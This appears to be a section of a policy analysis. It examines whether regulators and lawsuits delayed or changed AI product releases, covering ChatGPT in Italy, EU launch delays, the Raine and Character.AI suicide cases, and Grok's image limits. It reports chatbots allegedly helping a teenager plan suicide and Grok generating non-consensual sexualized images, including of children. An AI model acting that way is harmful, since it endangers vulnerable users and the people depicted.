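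Abiri's comparison with mutual destruction has another problem. Countries could be in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two companies racing to release. If so, showing that deregulation hurts everyone would not persuade any one country to stop. Abiri needs the stronger claim that a country harms itself by deregulating, whatever others do. This is most plausible for dangers that start within the country, such as a developer losing control of its own model or a criminal misusing a product sold there. In those cases, punishing a careless national champion protects the country that does it, and a government that believed this would have less reason to back down.

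## Have legal consequences changed what AI companies release, and when?

Several AI companies have withdrawn, delayed or altered a product after a regulator or a bereaved family took legal action. The legal action didn't necessarily cause these changes. A death that leads to a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and may trouble the company's own staff, so the company might have acted even if nobody had sued.

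### A test of cause

The case that the law caused a company to change a release is strong when the change came soon after a specific legal threat, the company cited the law as the reason either publicly or in internal documents, and similar products that the law didn't cover stayed the same.

The timing of a product change and the company's explanation for it can both mislead readers about whether the law caused it. AI companies change their products every few weeks, so some changes will follow a lawsuit by coincidence. A company that wants a law repealed has reason to blame it for engineering delays, and a company defending a lawsuit has reason to say it had already planned its new safeguards.

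The comparison with other products is the closest thing to an experiment, but it is better at showing that a law caused a change than at ruling that out. If a product changes only where the law applies, the law is the likely cause, but it may also be the cause of a change made everywhere, because running two versions often costs more than changing the product everywhere.

### Italy's order and Italy's fine

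On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off access in Italy. The Garante also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data and objected that the company did not check users' ages.

In April the Garante offered terms for lifting the order, which Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* lists. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and let people object to their data being used in training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also had to let people correct or erase false statements about themselves, and ask Italian users to confirm that they were adults. It had until 15 May to run a public information campaign and until 30 September to introduce a proper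 age verification system.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI said it had met the regulators' conditions, according to *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023). Its changes included a tool to check ages at sign-up and a form that let users in the European Union keep their data out of training.

The timing of the changes and OpenAI's own explanation both suggest that the order caused them. The comparison with other countries is less clear. The objection form was for Europeans, which suggests that OpenAI created it because of European law. But ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) noted that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe, and three days before ChatGPT returned, OpenAI had given users everywhere a setting that kept their chats out of training. Privacy-conscious customers may have wanted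 that setting regardless of the order. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) concludes that OpenAI made the changes because a regulator forced it to, and their speed is hard to explain otherwise.

The fine achieved much less. In November 2024, 19 months after the order, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million under the GDPR. OpenAI had done enough to get its service back, but the Garante found, among other things, that it had never run the information campaign it was required to run after the service resumed.

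A Rome court annulled the Garante's fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land, the court found that the Garante lacked jurisdiction. The Irish regulator had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, which made Ireland responsible for the case, and the Garante issued its fine nine months later. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the case produced the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when companies launched generative AI to the public.

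The month without Italy probably cost OpenAI little. When it announced its appeal, the company complained that the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. The greater danger was that if OpenAI refused Italy's terms, other countries would copy Italy and the company could lose access to all of Europe. Regulators in Spain, France, Poland and Germany opened investigations that spring, and the European authorities set up a joint task force. DeepSeek did not reach an agreement with the Garante and lost its place in the Italian app stores.

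### Products that reached Europe late

Other companies waited before they entered the European market. The table shows some of the clearest delays.

| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | almost 4 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | almost 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
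| Live translation on Apple's earphones | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |

Google planned to launch Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, in the EU in June 2023, but delayed it until July after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said Google hadn't yet given it enough information about privacy. By then Google had added clearer explanations and more controls for users. Bard had been available since March in Britain, which had a privacy law almost identical to the EU's, so the difference in timing can be explained by the Irish regulator's questions before the launch rather than by the wording of the law.

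Apple's case is the closest to a controlled experiment. In June 2024, Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. The Act requires the largest technology platforms to work with rivals' products, and Apple argued that this could compromise its users' security. The EU can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, over three times the AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models. The Digital Markets Act covered the operating systems of iPhones and iPads but not Macs. When Apple Intelligence came out that October, people in the EU could use it on a Mac but not on an iPhone.

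However, Apple was campaigning against the Digital Markets Act, so it gained politically by letting customers blame the law for the delay. The features also did not work in French, German, Italian or Spanish until they reached European iPhones in March 2025, so many Europeans would have waited until then anyway. And because the Act protects competition, it gave Apple no reason to spend those five months checking whether its AI was dangerous.

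#### Meta's pause

Meta paused its plan to train AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU in June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the regulator with bringing about substantial changes to the plan. By the time Meta went ahead in May 2025, it had given people clearer notices and an easier way to object, and had added filters to keep personal information out of the models' answers.

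Meta also paused training on British posts, but announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead, eight months before it did so in the EU. It never stopped training on American posts. This is good evidence that European regulators caused the longer pause.

The pause did not delay Meta's models, though. The company used other data and released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, both while European posts were off limits. X made a similar concession in 2024 after the Irish regulator asked a court to stop it from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts. X agreed to stop permanently, but only for posts from about three months of that year.

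In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. It still planned to offer them in Britain. The next year, its Llama 4 license denied companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models. Withholding the models was a stronger response than delaying them, but it had little to do with safety, since the same models were free to download elsewhere.

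#### Delays without a clear reason

Anthropic opened its Claude website to EU users in May 2024, ten months after it did so in the United States and Britain, and did not attribute the delay to the law in its launch announcement. The company may have been waiting for legal advice, or short of staff and computing power. A delay like this is evidence of deterrence only if the reason for it is known.

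Companies still withheld or delayed some AI features in Europe in 2026. In January OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps, but not in the EU, Switzerland or Britain. Switzerland and Britain are outside the EU but have similar privacy and medical laws, so those laws are a more likely reason than the AI Act. The law also apparently delayed a safeguard. The same month, OpenAI began estimating users' ages to protect teenagers, but said this would reach the EU some weeks later because of regional requirements.

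The AI Act itself has had less visible effect on launch dates. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and five days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe and America at the same time. The European Commission could not fine companies under those rules for another year, so they risked less by rushing a launch than they do now.

### ChatGPT and the Raine family's lawsuit

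Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing for the model, GPT-4o, into one week to launch it a day before a Google event. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that OpenAI has disputed the allegations in such lawsuits.

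The claim about testing makes this case unusually relevant to release dates. If a jury accepted that claim, other developers would learn that rushing a launch can increase the damages they owe years later.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which said the company had planned to write about the subject later but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to share more now. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised parental controls within a month, and it introduced them in September. OpenAI also said the work was already under way, which The Independent read as indirectly suggesting that the changes were not a direct response to Adam Raine's death.

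OpenAI's lawyers had a reason to encourage that reading. Under California law, plaintiffs generally can't use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, but that rule doesn't cover strict liability claims, which the Raines also made. A statement that OpenAI had added controls because of the lawsuit could therefore have hurt the company in court.

Besides the lawsuit, OpenAI faced pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its plan to become a more ordinary for-profit company. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited this review as an incentive beyond user safety. OpenAI probably worried more about officials obstructing the restructuring than about the damages in one case.

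The lawsuit very likely made OpenAI announce the controls sooner. It is less certain that it made OpenAI release them sooner, because the company could have been building them for months and the news coverage alone might have hurried it. OpenAI continued to add protections after the initial publicity had passed. In August 2026 it introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users are placed in it automatically if OpenAI's system judges them to be under 18. By then OpenAI faced lawsuits from several families, so the legal threat had continued throughout the period of these changes.

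### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or celebrities. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The day she sued, the company announced measures to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More families sued over the following year.

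In October 2025 the company went much further and announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that until then their chats would be limited to two hours a day at first, and less each week. Teenagers could still make short videos and stories with the characters.

By then, Character.AI faced several legal threats. In May, a federal judge had refused to dismiss Garcia's case. In September, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies, and in October, California had passed its law on companion chatbots. The day before the announcement, two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

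Character.AI said it decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s after feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, said the company would eventually have done it anyway, according to Deccan Herald. Even if so, the law may have affected when the company made the change.

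Comparisons with other countries and companies do little to show whether lawsuits led Character.AI to end teenagers' chats with its characters. Australian teenagers lost the chats on the same day as Americans, according to the Australian regulator eSafety. American courts have no power to protect Australians, but eSafety had sent Character.AI its own legal demand for information that October. OpenAI is a more useful comparison because it faced a similar lawsuit and kept ChatGPT open to teenagers. But Character.AI was a more obvious target because its whole business was talking to characters, and as a smaller company it could less easily afford to keep fighting.

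Giving up teenage users may also have cost the company fairly little money. Registered minors held about 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts in November 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), though children who lied about their age may have held others.

After the ban, the company still faced legal claims over earlier harm. Kentucky's attorney general sued in January 2026, alleging that the platform encouraged suicide and self-injury. The same month, the company agreed to settle five families' cases, including Garcia's.

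#### What caused the bankruptcy?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. Judging by the company's own figures, the families' lawsuits do not seem to have destroyed it.

In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without ranking them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs first, with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as contributing factors. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

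The company's finances support that account. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Koebler's reporting on the chief executive's declaration, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff between January and August 2026, an average of about $9.5 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month, before legal costs.

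Legal trouble could still have done harm beyond legal bills. Age checks and content filters annoyed adult users, and investors may have been unwilling to lend more money to a company that could face an unknown number of future lawsuits. But investors kept funding OpenAI and Anthropic, which also faced lawsuits while spending heavily on computing. Liability probably made the failure come sooner, but a company in this position needed new money whether or not anyone sued it.

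Character.ai announced the winning bids on 2 December. A buyer called Smirks and Pangs offered more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a license to some of the technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. A judge is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

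If the judge approves, the platform will keep running under a new owner after the bankruptcy. Any families who later win damages may have to share what remains of about $52 million with other creditors, a small-scale example of the judgment-proof problem.

Legal pressure may also have changed the terms of the sale. On 24 November, Bonta and a coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of users' private chats, including those of children. Eight days later, the company said that the buyer would not receive any accounts of users under 18. It didn't say whether it was responding to the objection or had planned this from the start.

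### Grok's image limits

At the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did, sometimes with pictures of children. Indonesia and Malaysia responded by blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, and California's attorney general opened a separate investigation on 14 January.

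X changed the product twice in that period. On 9 January it limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, which British ministers criticized as turning an unlawful service into a premium one. On 14 January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, and that it would block users from generating such pictures in places where doing so was illegal.

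The law almost certainly caused that last restriction, since the company set different limits on the same tool in different countries and gave the law as the reason. The worldwide limit on editing is harder to attribute to the law. X was also facing public disgust, and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove its app from their stores, which could have cost it more than a fine.

The restrictions were also incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still produced sexualized pictures for most of their requests, even when they said the people shown had not consented. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within about three weeks, after X promised further safeguards.

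The EU's ban on AI systems that create intimate images without consent began to apply on 2 December, eleven months after the Grok scandal. If a developer holds back an image generator because of the ban, the law will have influenced a product before its release, which did not happen with Grok.

### Which responses slowed deployment?

Most of the changes don't count as slowing deployment, because the product came out on schedule and stayed available.

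| Response | Examples | Did it slow deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Later release in one place | Bard, Apple Intelligence and Meta's assistant in the EU | Yes, in that place |
| Access withdrawn after release | ChatGPT in Italy; Character.AI's chats for minors | Yes, for those users |
| Safeguard added after release | ChatGPT's parental controls; most of Grok's image limits | No |
| Document published | Safety frameworks under California's SB 53 | No |
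| No change in timing | GPT-5 in Europe | No |

Withdrawing access counts as a change in what companies release because it keeps people from using a product until the company fixes it, or permanently. But it comes late. ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italy acted, and teenagers had been using Character.AI for about three years before they were banned. If a chatbot harms some of its users, a late withdrawal still protects the rest.

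The law's effect is clearest in the documents companies publish. In December 2025, Anthropic released a framework that it said was its way of complying with SB 53, but the law did not require it to delay anything.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors also didn't delay any releases. It required the company to destroy the pirated books but left its models on sale. OpenAI likewise kept developing new models while it strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack.

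The cases that did slow deployment involved access to a market rather than a fine set by a court. OpenAI in Italy and Google with Bard needed a regulator's cooperation to return to or enter a market, and they lost customers every day until they had it. Apple and Meta also stayed out of a market until they were satisfied with the legal position. OpenAI paid nothing in the end for its launch in Italy, but it changed its product in four weeks because it couldn't operate there otherwise.

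### The missing worldwide delay

No frontier developer in these cases postponed a major model everywhere because it feared a legal penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic cited safety as the reason for the delays they announced in autumn 2026. The closest case is the June 2026 export control on Anthropic's models, but that was a direct order, not a penalty the company was trying to avoid.

Delays in Europe didn't spread worldwide because the companies could hold a product back there and release it elsewhere. Google lost less than four months of European business with Bard while it sought users in more than 180 other countries and territories. A legal threat in a company's home market is harder to avoid. A developer based in California can't easily keep a model from Californians, and it would lose many of its best customers if it tried.

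Outsiders could easily miss a worldwide delay caused by the law. Developers rarely announce release dates far in advance, so a delay from March to May usually leaves no public trace. A company may also drop a feature on its lawyers' advice before anyone outside has heard of it, and its conversations with those lawyers are normally confidential, even in a lawsuit.

Companies also choose which reason to give for a delay, so the public record probably understates the law's role in decisions about worldwide releases and overstates it in decisions about European ones. A developer sounds responsible if it tells customers it delayed a model for safety, but admitting that it feared a lawsuit invites questions about what it was afraid a court would find. Both reasons may be true, since a dangerous model is more likely to lead to a lawsuit. In Europe, a company that dislikes a law can blame it for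 the absence of a product that wasn't ready.

Some of this secrecy may now end. Anthropic's shares trade publicly, so it has to tell investors about events that significantly affect its business, which could include a legal obstacle to a major release. The Raine family's lawyers can demand documents about how OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date, and California can demand internal messages about the Hugging Face tests.

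Regulators could learn more by recording when each model finished training and when the public got access. Suppose the average gap for frontier models was six weeks before the European Commission gained its powers in August 2026, and nine weeks afterwards. Suppose the gap for smaller models, which the strictest rules don't cover, rose from four weeks to five. One week of the frontier increase would then probably have some other cause, such as a shortage of computing power, leaving an estimated legal effect of two weeks. That estimate would be rough, because there are only a few frontier releases a year, and it would exclude any model that a company abandoned.
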